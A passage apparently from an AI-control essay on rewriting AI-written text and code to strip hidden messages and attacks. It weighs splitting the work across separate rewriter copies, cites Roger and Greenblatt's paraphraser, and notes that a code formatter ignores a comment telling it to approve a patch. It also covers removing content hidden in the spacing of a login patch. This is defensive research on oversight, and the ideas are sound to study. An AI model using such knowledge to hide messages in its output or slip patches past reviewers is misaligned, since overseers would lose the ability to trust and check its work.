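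Separate copies of the rewriter could each handle a small piece, such as one sentence or one function, so that no copy reads an attack spread over the whole text. This borrows the idea behind security amplification and has similar limits. A twenty-word sentence of typical English has about 10^16 possibilities, which is between the size Christiano thought fairly safe and the size he thought quite unsafe. Small pieces also make rewriting harder. Roger and Greenblatt's more careful paraphraser saw the question and the whole answer and kept only what was relevant, which a copy that sees one sentence cannot do. A copy that sees one function cannot tell whether the rest of the program depends on the order of that function's steps.

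The company can do some of the rewriting without a model. A program that puts code into a standard layout processes the entire patch, but it does not act on a comment that tells it to approve the patch. The firewall that Fisk and colleagues built is a rewriter of this kind. Such a program can remove anything hidden in the spacing of the login patch and delete every comment. Renaming the functions sensibly or rewording the explanation still requires a model or person that understands them.
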